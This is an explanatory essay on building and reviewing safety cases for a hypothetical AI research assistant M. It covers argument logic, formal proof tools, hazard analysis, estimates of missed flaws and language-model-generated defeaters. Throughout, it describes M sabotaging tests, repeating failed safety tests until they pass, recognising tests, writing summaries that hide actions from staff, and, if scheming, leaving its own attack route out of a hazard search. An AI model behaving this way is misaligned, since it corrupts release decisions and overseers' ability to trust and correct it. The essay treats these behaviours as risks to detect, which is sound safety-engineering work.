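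Inconsistent premises entail every claim. Suppose one branch of M's safety case has the premise that monitors read every action before it runs (R). Another branch, meant to show that monitoring will not slow M down, has the premise that they read only a sample, so R is false. R entails "R is true or M is harmless", since an "or" statement needs only one true part. But the second branch makes R false, so the other part must be true, and M is harmless. The same reasoning would prove that M is dangerous, or any other claim.

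A safety argument can contain contradictory premises by accident, because the statements may be fifty pages apart and each may look sensible where it stands. A proof program can then use the contradiction to prove the top claim. The best protection is to describe one situation in which all the premises are true. If nobody can, the argument is worthless even if it is valid.

Redundancy is less serious, and in a safety case it may be deliberate. Rushby found an example in DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, in the section on reviewing the software's high-level requirements. To show that these match the requirements for the whole system, it's enough to show that they leave nothing out, get nothing wrong and add nothing extra. The section has objectives for this and five others, such as that the requirements be verifiable. Rushby suggests that some of the five are there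 to raise confidence that engineers can carry out the main checks correctly. In a deductive argument, such an objective belongs one level down, as support for a premise.

### Model M in symbols

The argument about M is short enough to check completely by hand. It involves four statements, each of which may be true or false:

- s: Staff saw sabotage in testing.
- t: Some copy of M committed sabotage in testing.
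- u: Some copy commits sabotage by itself in use.
- h: M causes serious damage in use.

Subclaim A is "not s". Subclaim B, that everything M does in use is of a kind it also did in testing, becomes "if u, then t". The conclusion is "not h". The gap consists of the three combinations of truth values in which A and B hold but h is true.

| t | u | What happens | Side-claim that excludes it |
|---|---|---|---|
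| True | True | Staff miss sabotage in testing and M repeats it in use | W1 |
| False | False | No copy commits sabotage by itself, but copies do damage together | W2 |
| True | False | Staff miss sabotage in testing; M does not repeat it, but copies do damage together | W1 or W2 |

The top two rows are the altered script and the vanishing error runs. Nobody had considered the combination in the bottom row, but no new side-claim is needed to rule it out. In symbols, W1 is "if t, then s" and W2 is "if h, then u". With both in place, M cannot do damage while the premises are true, so the step is deductive.

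The argument also passes the other checks. The premises are consistent, because they all hold when s, t, u and h are false. None of them is redundant. Without B, for example, M could behave perfectly in testing and commit sabotage in use, as a model that recognises tests might.

The staff can add W2 without rebuilding the tree. Bloomfield and Rushby describe two ways to insert a missing premise, either as another subclaim below the existing step or in a new step above it. The second is neater here. The existing branch keeps its evidence but now supports only the weaker claim that no single copy commits sabotage in use. A new step above it combines that claim with W2 to reach the conclusion.

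The remaining mismatch is that the argument ends with "M causes no serious damage", but top claim C is now that the chance of serious damage is at most 1 in 100. If all four premises are true, no serious damage occurs, so the chance of serious damage can't exceed the chance that at least one premise is false. It would therefore be enough to show that each premise has at most a 1 in 400 chance of being false. That would be hard to show for W1, which depends on people reading records without missing anything.

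### What the tools check

People don't reliably find faults of this kind in long documents. Greenwell and colleagues found logical fallacies in all three industrial safety cases they examined, but the two reviewers of each case found considerably different flaws. Software can help, but some of it checks much less than a reader might assume from its output.

The simplest check is whether each branch concludes with exactly the claim that the step above it needs, not just a similar one. Clarissa, a set of tools for Assurance 2.0, largely enforces this as the user draws the tree. It also checks that there is a single top claim and that every branch ends in evidence or a declared assumption. But Bloomfield and Rushby explain that Clarissa does not interpret the claims. It treats every step as sound unless a user attaches a defeater.

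The original split of C into A and B, with no side-claims, would therefore pass as long as both subclaims had evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby would call it "logically valid", because they count each step as a premise and check only whether the steps connect. They reserve "fully valid" for arguments in which people have also judged each step to be deductive and dealt with the defeaters. A reader told that a tool has found a safety case valid therefore needs to know which meaning is intended.

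Other tools try to take account of what the claims mean. Bloomfield and Rushby took part in experiments in which a language model translated claims into an object, a property and an environment. Doing this by hand for M is revealing:

| | Subclaim A | Top claim C | Premise that connects them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | One copy of M | Up to forty copies | W2 |
| Property | Staff saw no sabotage | M causes no serious damage | W1 |
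| Environment | Sealed-off test systems | The company's real systems | B |

All three entries change between A and C, and each change needs a premise. A program could flag missing premises by comparing the entries, without any information about AI.

Answer set programming is one way to automate such comparisons. The user writes facts and rules, and a solver works out which conclusions can hold together. The solver s(CASP) works backwards from a question through the rules and can give the reasons for its answer. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) applies it to Assurance 2.0. According to SRI International, where Rushby works, Clarissa can use a language model to translate claims into logic and then use s(CASP) to examine consistency, some kinds of well-formedness and completeness. The solver can only check completeness against the rules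 it is given. If nobody wrote down that copies of M can interact, it can't report that the argument ignores interactions.

Proof assistants such as Lean are stricter, because a small, trusted program checks every inference in a proof written by a person or another program. Murphy, Chechik and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Deductive Assurance Cases*, proposed using Lean for safety arguments. *PLACIDUS* (2024) extends formal argument templates to families of related products, formalises the foundations in Lean, and tries the method on part of a safety case for a line of medical devices. Templates save work because once somebody has proved that a type of split is deductive under certain conditions, later users only have to establish that those conditions hold.

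Patrick Graydon, a NASA researcher, has questioned whether formalising safety arguments is worthwhile. Most people who need to read a safety case can't read formal logic, so fewer people might be able to criticise a formal version competently than an English one. He proposed experiments to test whether the benefits are real. Trials like the one with medical devices show that a method is feasible, but someone would have to compare reviewers who use it with reviewers who don't to learn whether it helps them find more faults. Until someone makes that comparison, it seems sensible to keep the English argument as the main document and use formal versions to check it.

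### What a checked proof leaves open

The objection that formal checking is too expensive is much weaker than it was, because by 2026 AI systems could write long proofs for Lean to check. A company no longer needs a specialist to spend weeks proving one step, so it can test every step in the tree. For each step, it can ask an AI for a proof, ask for a situation where the subclaims are true but the claim they support is false, remove each subclaim in turn, and search for contradictions.

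Making proofs easier to produce does not make the translation from English more reliable. Suppose an AI system defines damage as deleting a file and proves in Lean that M, which has no permission to delete files, cannot damage the research archive. The proof is correct, but M can still alter a script so that a wrong result enters the archive. That is damage in the sense of C, but not under the definition used in the proof. The computer scientist Cliff Jones, whom Bloomfield and Rushby quote, made the general point decades ago that whether a formal specification does something useful "is an issue which is not susceptible to mathematical argument".

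Some formal work makes this limit explicit. *Integration of Formal Proof into Unified Assurance Cases with Isabelle/SACM* (2020) describes a security argument for Tokeneer, a system that controls entry to a secure area. The argument includes a machine-checked proof of one security property and records who proved it, when, and with which version of the software. It lists the validation claim, roughly that the formal property is the right one, as an assumption.

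*Using a Perfect Argument in an Imperfect World* (Goodenough and Weinstock, 2015) lists three doubts that remain when a proof is part of a safety case. The proof may contain a bug, the mathematical model may not match the real system, or the theorem may not express the property that matters. Checking the proof in Lean makes a bug very unlikely but doesn't address the other two doubts.

Goodenough and Weinstock illustrate the problem with a triangle. By Pythagoras's theorem, a right-angled triangle with short sides of 3 and 4 has a long side of exactly 5. An engineer might use the theorem to claim, with 99% confidence, that the long side of a physical triangle is within 0.02 of 5. The evidence is that the short sides are within 0.02 of 3 and 4, and the angle is within one degree of a right angle, each with 99% confidence. Goodenough and Weinstock calculate that this evidence justifies only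 66% confidence that the long side is within 0.02 of 5. The theorem is certain, but small differences between the model and the physical triangle are enough to defeat the claim.

For software, they suggest checks on the model itself. Their example is a proof, based on a diagram of the system's possible states, that nobody can start an engine without authentication. It's reassuring if every state in the diagram can be reached, because otherwise "start engine" might be unreachable for everyone, and the proof would succeed for the wrong reason. It also helps if the property could not be proved in earlier versions of the model, since this suggests the proof can fail when something is wrong.

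M's company can use the same idea. Before anyone asks for a proof, staff should settle the formal definition of damage and try it on cases they already understand. If the definition does not count the vanishing error runs as damage, it is wrong, and no proof that uses it can support C. The order matters because a person or AI system that writes the definition and the proof together can make the proof easier by weakening the definition.

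### Safety engineers on AI safety arguments

Some safety engineers think that AI researchers have borrowed the diagrams of safety cases without enough of the practice behind them. Feakins and colleagues at the University of York give the example of the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues, which places evidence about monitoring directly beneath the claim about novel attacks. An explicit argument linking the two would have exposed the missing premise that attackers can do little harm before the developer responds.

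Feakins and colleagues also criticise AI safety cases for concentrating on the moment of deployment. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in tests. If M might recognise tests, more of them can't do much to support B, but records of how the company trained M could. For instance, they could show whether training ever rewarded M for behaving differently when observed. Feakins and colleagues doubt that formal methods will work for general-purpose neural networks, because people have long questioned whether these methods are practical even for much simpler software.

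Their own example also has a gap. They use Goal Structuring Notation, a common way of drawing safety arguments, and their top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They list two example hazards beneath it. The system could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or it could be deceptively aligned, meaning that it only appears to share its developers' aims. For each hazard, they argue that the developer controls it during development, at deployment and afterwards. But an honest model with no knowledge of such weapons could still help somebody carry out a catastrophic cyberattack, so controlling both hazards does not entail the top claim. The example is only a case study, and a narrower top claim would fix it. To keep the broad claim, the writer would have to find out which other hazards belong on the list.

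## Searching for the cases a split leaves out

Reviewers can use logic to confirm that a list of hazards is sufficient if it is complete, but not to find hazards that nobody has listed. Suppose the staff at M's company split C by hazard and list three: M alters a test script, M deletes results, and copies of M do damage in combination. The side-claim is that M has no other way to cause serious damage, which here means spoiling or losing a result used in a release decision. To test the side-claim, reviewers have to look for a fourth hazard.

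### Hazard analysis

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, a team takes one part of a design at a time and states what it is supposed to do. The team then applies a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "more" and "reverse", each of which suggests a departure from the intended behavior. For every departure that could happen, the team looks for causes and consequences. Using a fixed set forces people to consider departures they would not otherwise have thought of.

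One of M's jobs is to run each safety test on a new model once and record the result before the release meeting.

| Guide word | Possible departure |
|---|---|
| No | M deletes the result to free disc space |
| More | M repeats a failed test until it passes |
| Part of | M records the average score but not the worst one |
| As well as | M also copies the test questions into notes that later become training data for the new model |
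| Reverse | M reads a high score as good when it is bad |
| Other than | M tests the previous version of the new model |
| Late | The result arrives after the meeting |

Only the first of these is on the staff's list. M could have a good reason for repeating failed tests, since many failures come from network faults. But suppose the new model misbehaves in one run out of five. If M runs each test up to three times and records a failure only when all three runs fail, it will record a failure for one test in 125. The new model will then look much safer to the people at the release meeting than it is, even though M has not altered a script or deleted a result.

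*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* proposes applying guide words to every claim, assumption and item of evidence in the argument as well. For W1, the side-claim that staff would have noticed any sabotage in testing, "late" raises the question of whether they would have noticed it before the company deployed M.

A fault tree works in the opposite direction. The analyst starts with a harmful event and asks what could cause it, joining the causes with "or" if any one is enough and with "and" if all are necessary. The analyst can then read off the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that produce the harm. This is good for finding combinations of events that look harmless separately. For example, the company loses all trace of an error run only if the run is missing from both the results table and the logs. An analyst who asks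 which copy of M could cause each of these will soon find the vanishing error runs. But someone has to name the harmful event first, and the analyst can still leave a cause out of an "or", as with a hazard in a list.

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, concentrates on control. Analysts draw a control structure, a diagram showing who or what gives instructions to each part of the system and what information comes back. For each instruction, they ask whether harm could follow in any of four situations:

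- The controller does not give the instruction.
- The controller gives it when it should not.
- The controller gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order.
- The instruction stops too soon or continues for too long.

They then look for explanations, such as missing or false feedback. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* presents a similar diagram with eleven components, including the model's memory and tools and the people who could intervene.

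At M's company, staff can pause a copy of M, and they decide when to do so from a daily summary of its actions. Asking about the instruction to pause reveals two more problems. Staff may fail to pause a copy that is doing damage, because another copy of M writes the summary and omits whatever it classes as routine. They may also pause a copy after it has removed old results from the server but before it has written them to the archive, which would lose those results. The guide words did not suggest either problem because the team had not applied them to what staff do with M.

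### Questions for each step and known fallacies

Hazard analysis examines the system, whereas a search for defeaters examines the argument. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes fault trees, which identify events that contribute to hazards, from defeaters, which target weaknesses in the reasoning. A reviewer needs both, since an argument that mentions every hazard can still contain a wrong inference from the evidence about one of them.

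The five blocks of Assurance 2.0 tend to fail in different ways, so reviewers can ask a different question about each.

| Block | Question | A possible answer for M |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | What would the vague claim rule out that the precise one allows? | M delays safety work for weeks without producing a wrong result |
| Substitution | How do the two objects differ, and could that matter? | On the real servers, other software changes files while M is working |
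| Decomposition | What fits under no item on the list? | Forty copies use up the computing budget, so a safety test never runs |
| Calculation | What mistake would make several of the numbers too low at once? | The estimates for both quarters rest on the same 2,000 tasks |
| Evidence incorporation | What else would have produced this evidence? | Faulty logging software would also produce 2,000 clean records |

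Reviewers can also work from a list of known fallacies. Greenwell and colleagues sorted the common fallacies in safety arguments into three groups, summarised in *Preventing Omission of Key Evidence Fallacy in Process-based Argumentations* by Ul Muram, Gallina and Gómez Rodríguez. In a relevance fallacy, the evidence has no bearing on the claim, as when staff cite M's high score in a programming contest. An acceptability fallacy relies on something reviewers should not accept, such as evidence that contradicts other evidence or merely restates the claim. M's own assurance that it would never commit sabotage comes close to restating the claim. In a sufficiency fallacy, the evidence is too weak or biased, or a crucial kind of evidence is missing.

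Ul Muram and colleagues wrote software to detect missing evidence in development plans. It compares a plan with a European standard for space software and reports gaps, such as a task whose assigned staff have no recorded qualification. It can do this because the standard lists the evidence each task requires, but nobody has such a list for M. Reviewers can use the fallacy list as a reminder that crucial evidence may be missing, but they have to work out for themselves what that evidence would be.

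### Incidents, borrowed lists and counter-cases

A past incident can refute a general premise quickly. The reviewer restates the premise without mentioning AI, then looks in any field for a case where it held and harm still followed, or where people relied on it and it turned out to be false. If M's staff assume they would notice a false record within days, the invented police tip that Anthropic found after ten weeks is a counterexample. The reviewers of DeepMind's argument used two costly software failures in the same way. The method can only find harms that resemble past ones, which is a serious limitation for a new technology.

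Reviewers can also borrow a list from another field. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* reports that the team behind the Robot-Corp example had already brainstormed defeaters when it compared its argument with British government guidance on insider risk, the danger that employees pose to their own organisation. The comparison showed that the argument had ignored the AI's possible influence over employees, and also that the AI might help a malicious employee become more skilled or obtain data for an outsider. The first omission suggests another hazard for M, which could persuade a researcher that a correct result is an error. The researcher could then discard it.

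In a counter-case, reviewers argue for the opposite conclusion with their own claims and evidence. The reviewers in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* brainstormed possible counter-cases and developed the three most promising. They followed Leveson's advice to try to show that the system is unsafe, and considered this a powerful remedy for confirmation bias in people who write safety cases.

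A counter-case about M has to be an argument that the chance of serious damage is above 1 in 100. Suppose M makes an honest but serious mistake in one task out of 5,000, or about four in 20,000 tasks. Forty copies produce more work than staff can check, so each mistake has perhaps a one-in-ten chance of affecting a release decision. The chance that at least one mistake affects a release decision is then about 33%.

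The numbers are guesses, but they are consistent with the test record, because at that error rate 2,000 test tasks would contain no serious mistake about two times in three. The counter-case depends on how often people check M's work before relying on it, which the company's argument doesn't mention. So the counter-case is useful even if its conclusion is wrong, because it gives the company a specific question to answer.

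### Writing separate lists first

Reviewers should each write down the cases they have found before they talk to one another. Once the first person has spoken, the others tend to look for similar cases, and someone with an odd idea may decide not to mention it.

The six reviewers of DeepMind's argument each began by reading it alone and listing their doubts. They report in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* that these lists together already contained many of the concerns they later developed over weeks of structured work. When they went back to the lists at the end, they found a few significant points they had never followed up and might otherwise have forgotten. They also advise outsiders to analyze for themselves how harm could occur before reading the developer's analysis.

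*Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) describes a controlled experiment on software inspection, in which people read code or documents to find defects. Inspections with two or four inspectors were significantly more effective than those with one, but four inspectors did little better than two. In a search for missing cases, a third reviewer with the same training may therefore add less than one from a different field.

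### Estimating how many cases everyone missed

Separate lists also let reviewers estimate how many cases nobody found. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks. Researchers at Bell Labs later applied the method to software inspection.

Suppose one reviewer finds 12 ways in which the argument about M could fail and another finds 10, with 6 in common. Between them they have found 16. The first reviewer found 6 of the second reviewer's 10 cases, which suggests that the first reviewer finds about 60% of all cases. If 12 is 60% of the total, the total is 20:

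estimated total = (first reviewer's cases × second reviewer's cases) / cases in common = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

On this estimate, both reviewers missed four cases.

With such small numbers, the estimate is rough. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, derive a better formula for the number missed when both people search for everything. Each reviewer's count of cases that the other did not find goes up by one before multiplication:

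expected number missed = (6 + 1) × (4 + 1) / 6 ≈ 5.8

Their formula for the standard deviation gives about 5.3, so anything from almost no missing cases to eleven would be unsurprising. An older formula by Chapman gives an estimate of 3.4 missing cases. El-Emam and Laitenberger found in simulations that Chapman's was the best of six formulas for deciding whether two inspectors should look again, but Webster and Kemp show that its estimates are often too low. Here, the difference between the two formulas' estimates is small compared with the uncertainty in either one. More reviewers would help, and *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) gives four reviewers as the minimum for suitable estimates.

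Shared blind spots are a worse problem than small numbers. The simple formula assumes that all cases are equally easy to find and that one reviewer's success with a case says nothing about the other's. Suppose instead that the argument has 30 flaws, 10 of them easy and 20 hard. Each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding any easy flaw and a 10% chance of finding any hard one. The average results would be:

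| | Flaws | Found by each reviewer | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10 | 9 | 8.1 |
| Hard | 20 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 30 | 11 | 8.3 |

The formula gives a total of 11 × 11 / 8.3, or about 14.6. The reviewers have found 13.7 flaws between them, so they appear to have missed only about one, when they have actually missed 16. The overlap is large because both of them found the easy flaws, and a larger overlap lowers the formula's estimate. Another ten flaws that neither reviewer could recognise would not change the counts.

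Webster and Kemp therefore suggest treating the estimate as a lower bound when some items are harder to find. But the estimate will be too high if one reviewer looks only at M's code and the other only at how staff use it, because their lists will barely overlap.

*Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) tried the method on lists of hazards, which are an input to a safety argument rather than the argument itself. Two contractors were competing to supply the same military equipment to the UK Ministry of Defence, and independent safety auditors compared their lists twice. At the first comparison, leaving aside some optional features that the customer later dropped, the contractors had 45 and 33 hazards with 22 in common. Together they had found 56 different hazards of an estimated 67.5. One had missed excessive vibration and the other inadequate ventilation. At the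 second comparison, they had 40 and 41 hazards with 35 in common, so they had found 46 of an estimated 47.

Caseley and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the search had matured, but the second estimate of the total is lower than the number of hazards already listed at the first comparison. The contractors may have merged or removed entries as their designs changed. A different auditor also made the second comparison, without having seen the first results, and may have been readier to count two descriptions as the same hazard. Matching descriptions takes judgement. For example, one contractor listed "human error" where the other listed inadequate training, stressful conditions and inadequate technical manuals. Reviewers of an argument would face the same difficulty, and probably more of it, because people can describe one flaw in reasoning in many ways. They should agree on matching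 rules before they count.

### How complete searches are in practice

Searches miss a lot even in established fields. A literature review that El-Emam and Laitenberger cite found that software inspections catch 57% of defects on average.

Caseley and colleagues report experiments in which Suokas compared several hazard analysis methods on industrial systems. Some methods had difficulty finding certain hazards, and in one case analysts missed over 40% of the hazards of one subsystem. In one study, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards. Analysts using HAZOP found 89% of the hazards that anyone found in the experiments, but only 71% of those that appeared in accident reports, counting only the type of hazard HAZOP is meant to find. The lower figure is more informative about blind spots because accidents can reveal hazards that every analyst missed. Even accident reports are incomplete,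 since some hazards may never have caused an accident.

Two teams that use the same method can agree closely. At several sites, the consultancy Process Improvement Institute had two equally expert teams carry out HAZOPs of the same unit. Their findings overlapped by 80%, and each team missed 5% of the major accident scenarios that the other had found. However, this comparison could not reveal scenarios that HAZOP tends to miss regardless of who applies it. Comparing different methods on one system is a better way to find those, and Suokas's results suggest that it is worth using more than one method.

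Other process safety researchers are also cautious about completeness. Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017), in *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, call hazard identification the weakest link in risk assessment and say that HAZOP does not guarantee completeness. MacGregor (2012), in *Comparing PHA Review Techniques*, notes that accident investigations repeatedly find hazards that review meetings missed. These engineers have decades of chemical plant accidents to learn from, so a search for the hazards of a frontier model will probably be less complete than theirs.

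A more modest aim, which Taylor argues for in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, is for analysts to know which types of hazard they have found and which they have not investigated. For M, the staff could note that they have applied guide words to the recording of results but not to the shared notes, and that they have not yet looked at what happens when a copy of M receives instructions from two people.

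### Defeaters from language models

Language models can produce long lists of possible defeaters in minutes. *CoDefeater* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-3.5 claims from two safety cases, one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN from its own beams and one for a small drone's battery. The model was given one claim at a time, with no description of the system, and asked to list every defeater it could. Of 123 defeaters that people had identified, it fully matched more than half, partly matched more than a third, and missed fewer than 15%.

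On the drone, the model also suggested five reasonable defeaters that the analysts had overlooked. One was that the drone might drain its battery by repeatedly dodging external interference, such as bird attacks. But some of its output was redundant or far-fetched, and it had trouble generating defeaters that challenged a claim's assumptions. In the collider case, one claim depended on monitoring a 10 MHz signal. Analysts had asked whether this was the right signal to monitor, but that question was missing from the model's output. This weakness is worrying in a search for gaps, since a gap is often an assumption that nobody has questioned.

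The models of 2026 are far stronger than GPT-3.5 and would probably match more of the human list. But the test measures agreement with human analysts, so a defeater that both the analysts and the model overlook does not lower the score. A better score therefore would not show that a model can find what people miss.

*AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) describes a tool that prompts a model for defeaters, each explaining what is wrong, where in the argument the problem lies and why it matters. Reviewers assessed 171 generated defeaters for the collider system and a car's adaptive cruise control. About 52% gave concrete information on all three points, and about 5% were beyond repair, for example because they were incoherent. In a separate trial, eight practitioners used the tool while developing safety cases and included about 32% of its defeaters. About 23% of the trial's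 defeaters came only from people and about 30% only from the model, which is a good reason to use both.

It is hard to say how many of these defeaters were useful, because experts disagree. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) analysed two reviewers' ratings of Viger's defeaters. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from −0.02 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. When the reviewers rated the explanations of why a problem with the cruise control mattered, they agreed on 42 out of 75 (56%), while chance alone would have produced about 57%.

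Rohlinger and colleagues trained a program to rate defeaters, using the ones on which the two reviewers agreed. It reproduced the ratings fairly well, with an average score of 0.84 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy. But learning from those ratings can make the program more consistent than the reviewers without making it better at judging what is missing. One of its measures of relevance is how closely a defeater's wording resembles the text of the safety case, and a hazard the author never thought of may have little in common with that text. Rohlinger and colleagues also cite Graydon, who found that people now use "defeater" for hazards and failure conditions as well as for flaws in logic, and warned that a generic search for defeaters may not replace safety analysis.

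Viger argues that a model's mistakes are fairly harmless in this role, because an invented defeater creates false doubt rather than false confidence. That is true of each invented defeater, but a search that misses real defeaters can create false confidence. If M's staff ask a model to look for missing hazards and it finds none, they may conclude that the list is complete.

The risk is greatest when the model that checks the argument also helped to write it, since it may miss the same cases again. Running the same model twice and comparing the lists does not solve this, because the two lists will probably overlap heavily and the overlap formula will then give an estimate of almost no missing cases.

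M's company could use M itself to look for missing hazards, since M knows the code and the tools better than most of the staff do. But if M were scheming, it could omit the route it planned to use and list many other hazards to make the search look thorough. An honest M might also fail to recognise that its own habits, such as repeating failed tests, are dangerous. A model from another developer is a safer choice, though it may have learned from much of the same text. Staff should write their own lists before they see the model's output. They can also remove a known hazard, such as the deletion of results, from the version of the argument they give the model and check whether it notices. If it does not, they should give little weight to its failure to find anything else.

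## Recording doubts and arguing by elimination

After searching for missing cases, the staff at M's company have a list of doubts, some serious and some far-fetched. They need a way to record each doubt, find out whether it is justified, and show what they did about it. Assurance 2.0 does this by attaching the doubts to the argument as defeaters. Eliminative argumentation goes further and makes the removal of doubts the argument itself.

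### What happens to a defeater

A defeater can start as a vague remark, such as Bloomfield and colleagues' example, "I think there's something missing here". A reviewer can attach it to any part of the tree, including a step, an item of evidence or another defeater. That part and everything above it then count as open until somebody investigates. The investigator turns the remark into a definite claim, with its own argument and evidence, and either confirms or refutes it.

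Suppose a reviewer attaches a doubt, or defeater, to the staff's side-claim that the three hazards on their list are the only ways M can cause serious damage. Staff read the logs and find that M has been repeating failed safety tests until they pass. This confirms the defeater, so the side-claim is wrong.

Goodenough's *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (2015) lists possible responses to evidence against a claim. Developers can fix the system, restrict the claim, show that the evidence is mistaken, or accept less confidence in the claim. M's company could fix the system by making the test software record every run. It could also stop using M for safety tests and restrict C to other work.

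After the fix, the defeater no longer applies. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest keeping it as a comment, since later reviewers may have the same worry. They also suggest rewriting it so that the revised argument refutes it. Here the defeater could become "M can hide failed runs", which is now false because the software records them all.

Many defeaters are false alarms. For example, if someone suspects the test records come from an earlier version of M, staff can compare the version number in each record with the deployed model's. A reviewer can also refute one defeater by attaching another to it, but only if the second adds something new. Answering "M is unsafe" with "it is not true that M is unsafe" only repeats the original claim.

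The remaining option is to accept a defeater as a residual doubt and record why its likelihood and impact are tolerable. For example, a copy of M might overwrite a result in the few seconds before the backup runs. Staff could accept this because it is unlikely, and because they would notice the loss and repeat the test.

Every defeater should end up either refuted or accepted. Safety engineers disagree about whether evaluators of a safety case should see the refuted ones. Bloomfield et al. quote a colleague, Shankar, who calls an assurance argument "a brief, not a debate", but they note that evaluators may want to know whether developers considered a particular doubt. The Clarissa tools can hide or show defeaters. Hiding them at first seems best, because outside reviewers can then list their own doubts before they see the developer's.

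### Three values and how they pass up the tree

Each claim in Assurance 2.0 is true, false or unsupported. "Unsupported" means that the current argument does not establish whether the claim is true or false. The values start at the bottom of the tree, and fixed rules determine the values further up.

| Part of the argument | Value |
|---|---|
| Claim with nothing beneath it | Unsupported |
| Declared and justified assumption | True |
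| Claim about what somebody measured | True if the evidence is present, otherwise unsupported |
| Claim about what the measurement means | True if the evidence strongly favours it, false if the evidence strongly contradicts it, otherwise unsupported |
| Claim above a step joined by "and" | True if the side-claim and all subclaims are true, otherwise unsupported |
| Claim above a step joined by "or" | True if the side-claim and at least one subclaim are true, otherwise unsupported |
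| Defeater accepted as a residual doubt | False |
| Claim with an ordinary defeater attached | Unaffected if the defeater is false, otherwise unsupported |

The rules treat an accepted doubt as false, just like a refuted one. A top claim can therefore be judged true even though several known doubts remain, so a decision-maker who sees "true" should also ask for the list of accepted doubts.

A confirmed defeater makes its target unsupported, not false, because most defeaters only give a reason for doubt. For example, M may still be harmless even if the test records come from the wrong version of it. A defeater that nobody has investigated also makes its target unsupported, so one remark from a reviewer is enough to reopen the whole safety case. The reader has to check the defeater's value to find out whether an unsupported claim has a confirmed problem or an unfinished investigation.

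### Why a false subclaim does not make its parent false

If testers catch M altering a script, then subclaim A, that no sabotage appeared in testing, is false. C could still be true, because the company might take away M's permission to edit scripts before deploying it, and M might then do no damage.

Every step has the form "if the side-claim and subclaims are true, the claim is true". If one of them is false, nothing follows about the claim. Inferring that the claim is also false is a fallacy called denying the antecedent. When subclaim A turns out to be false, one argument for claim C has failed, but C could still be true for another reason, so C should be recorded as "unsupported".

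A false subclaim would show that the claim is false if the subclaims were together equivalent to the claim. For example, "M loses no results from January to June" is equivalent to "M loses none from January to March" together with "M loses none from April to June". If M loses a result in February, the January-to-March subclaim is false, and so is the whole claim. Clarissa does not use such equivalences because it does not interpret what claims mean.

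Sabotage in testing is still a good reason to fear sabotage in use. A reviewer who thinks it is strong enough to show that C is false can attach an exact defeater, which states the negation of the claim it targets, so exactly one of the two is true. The reviewer then has to argue directly for "M will cause serious damage". When Bloomfield and colleagues published these rules in 2024, the Clarissa tools did not yet support reasoning with false claims.

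### The electric light

Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate the rules with the newly installed electric light, whose side-claim is that nothing besides the bulb, the switch and the wiring needs considering. A reviewer attaches a defeater to this side-claim, saying that the three subclaims are not enough. Beneath the defeater are three possibilities joined by "or". The bulb may work now but soon wear out, and the same may be true of the switch or the wiring. The values then pass upwards as follows:

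1. Evidence shows that the bulb is an LED, so "the bulb has a long life" is true.
2. This is an exact defeater for "the bulb works now but will soon wear out", which is therefore false.
3. Nobody has investigated the switch or the wiring, so the claims that they will soon fail are unsupported.
4. None of the three possibilities is true, so the reviewer's defeater is unsupported.
5. The side-claim it points to becomes unsupported, and so does the top claim.

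Although nobody has shown that any part of the light will fail soon, the writer cannot yet claim that the light will go on working, because the switch and the wiring haven't been shown to last. Besides redefining "OK", the writer has to split the argument into a branch about the present and a branch about the future. The writer then rewords the three possibilities as positive claims, joins them with "and" in the second branch, and marks the defeater as addressed.

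Bloomfield and colleagues made the example more elaborate than necessary to show how defeaters work at two levels. In practice, they would confirm the defeater with a one-line assumption that the light could fail in the near future, and revise the argument at once. M's staff can do the same when a doubt is obviously fair.

### Eliminative argumentation

Bloomfield and Rushby prefer positive arguments, which reviewers attack with defeaters and writers then repair. In *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012) start from doubts instead. In their view, a claim deserves confidence only to the extent that people have eliminated reasons to doubt it.

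The idea goes back to Francis Bacon, who argued in 1620 that scientists should not only collect cases that agree with a theory. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen later turned it into a system for grading evidence. Graydon (2016), in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, recounts Cohen's example of von Frisch's research on whether bees can distinguish colours. Von Frisch tested whether bees would return to a source of sugar on blue cardboard. They might have been recognising its smell or shape instead of its colour, so he varied those too. Repeating the trial many times with the same smell and shape would not have removed either doubt.

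Goodenough and colleagues express confidence as the number of doubts eliminated out of the number identified. They call this a Baconian probability, and later write it as i|n, or "i out of n". Unlike the fractions 2/4 and 1/2, the values 2|4 and 1|2 are different, because the first leaves two doubts and the second leaves one. A value of 0|4 means that nobody has eliminated any of the four doubts, not that the claim is false.

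They contrast this with ordinary probability, using the example of a program with four blocks of code. Each block has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing an error so bad that running the block always reveals it. The chance that the program has no such error is 99.6% before any test and 99.9% after one successful test that runs three of the blocks, which looks like a small gain. The count for these four doubts goes from 0|4 to 3|4, which shows that one block remains untested. The count is a better guide to what to test next, but someone deciding whether to run the program would probably rather know the probability.

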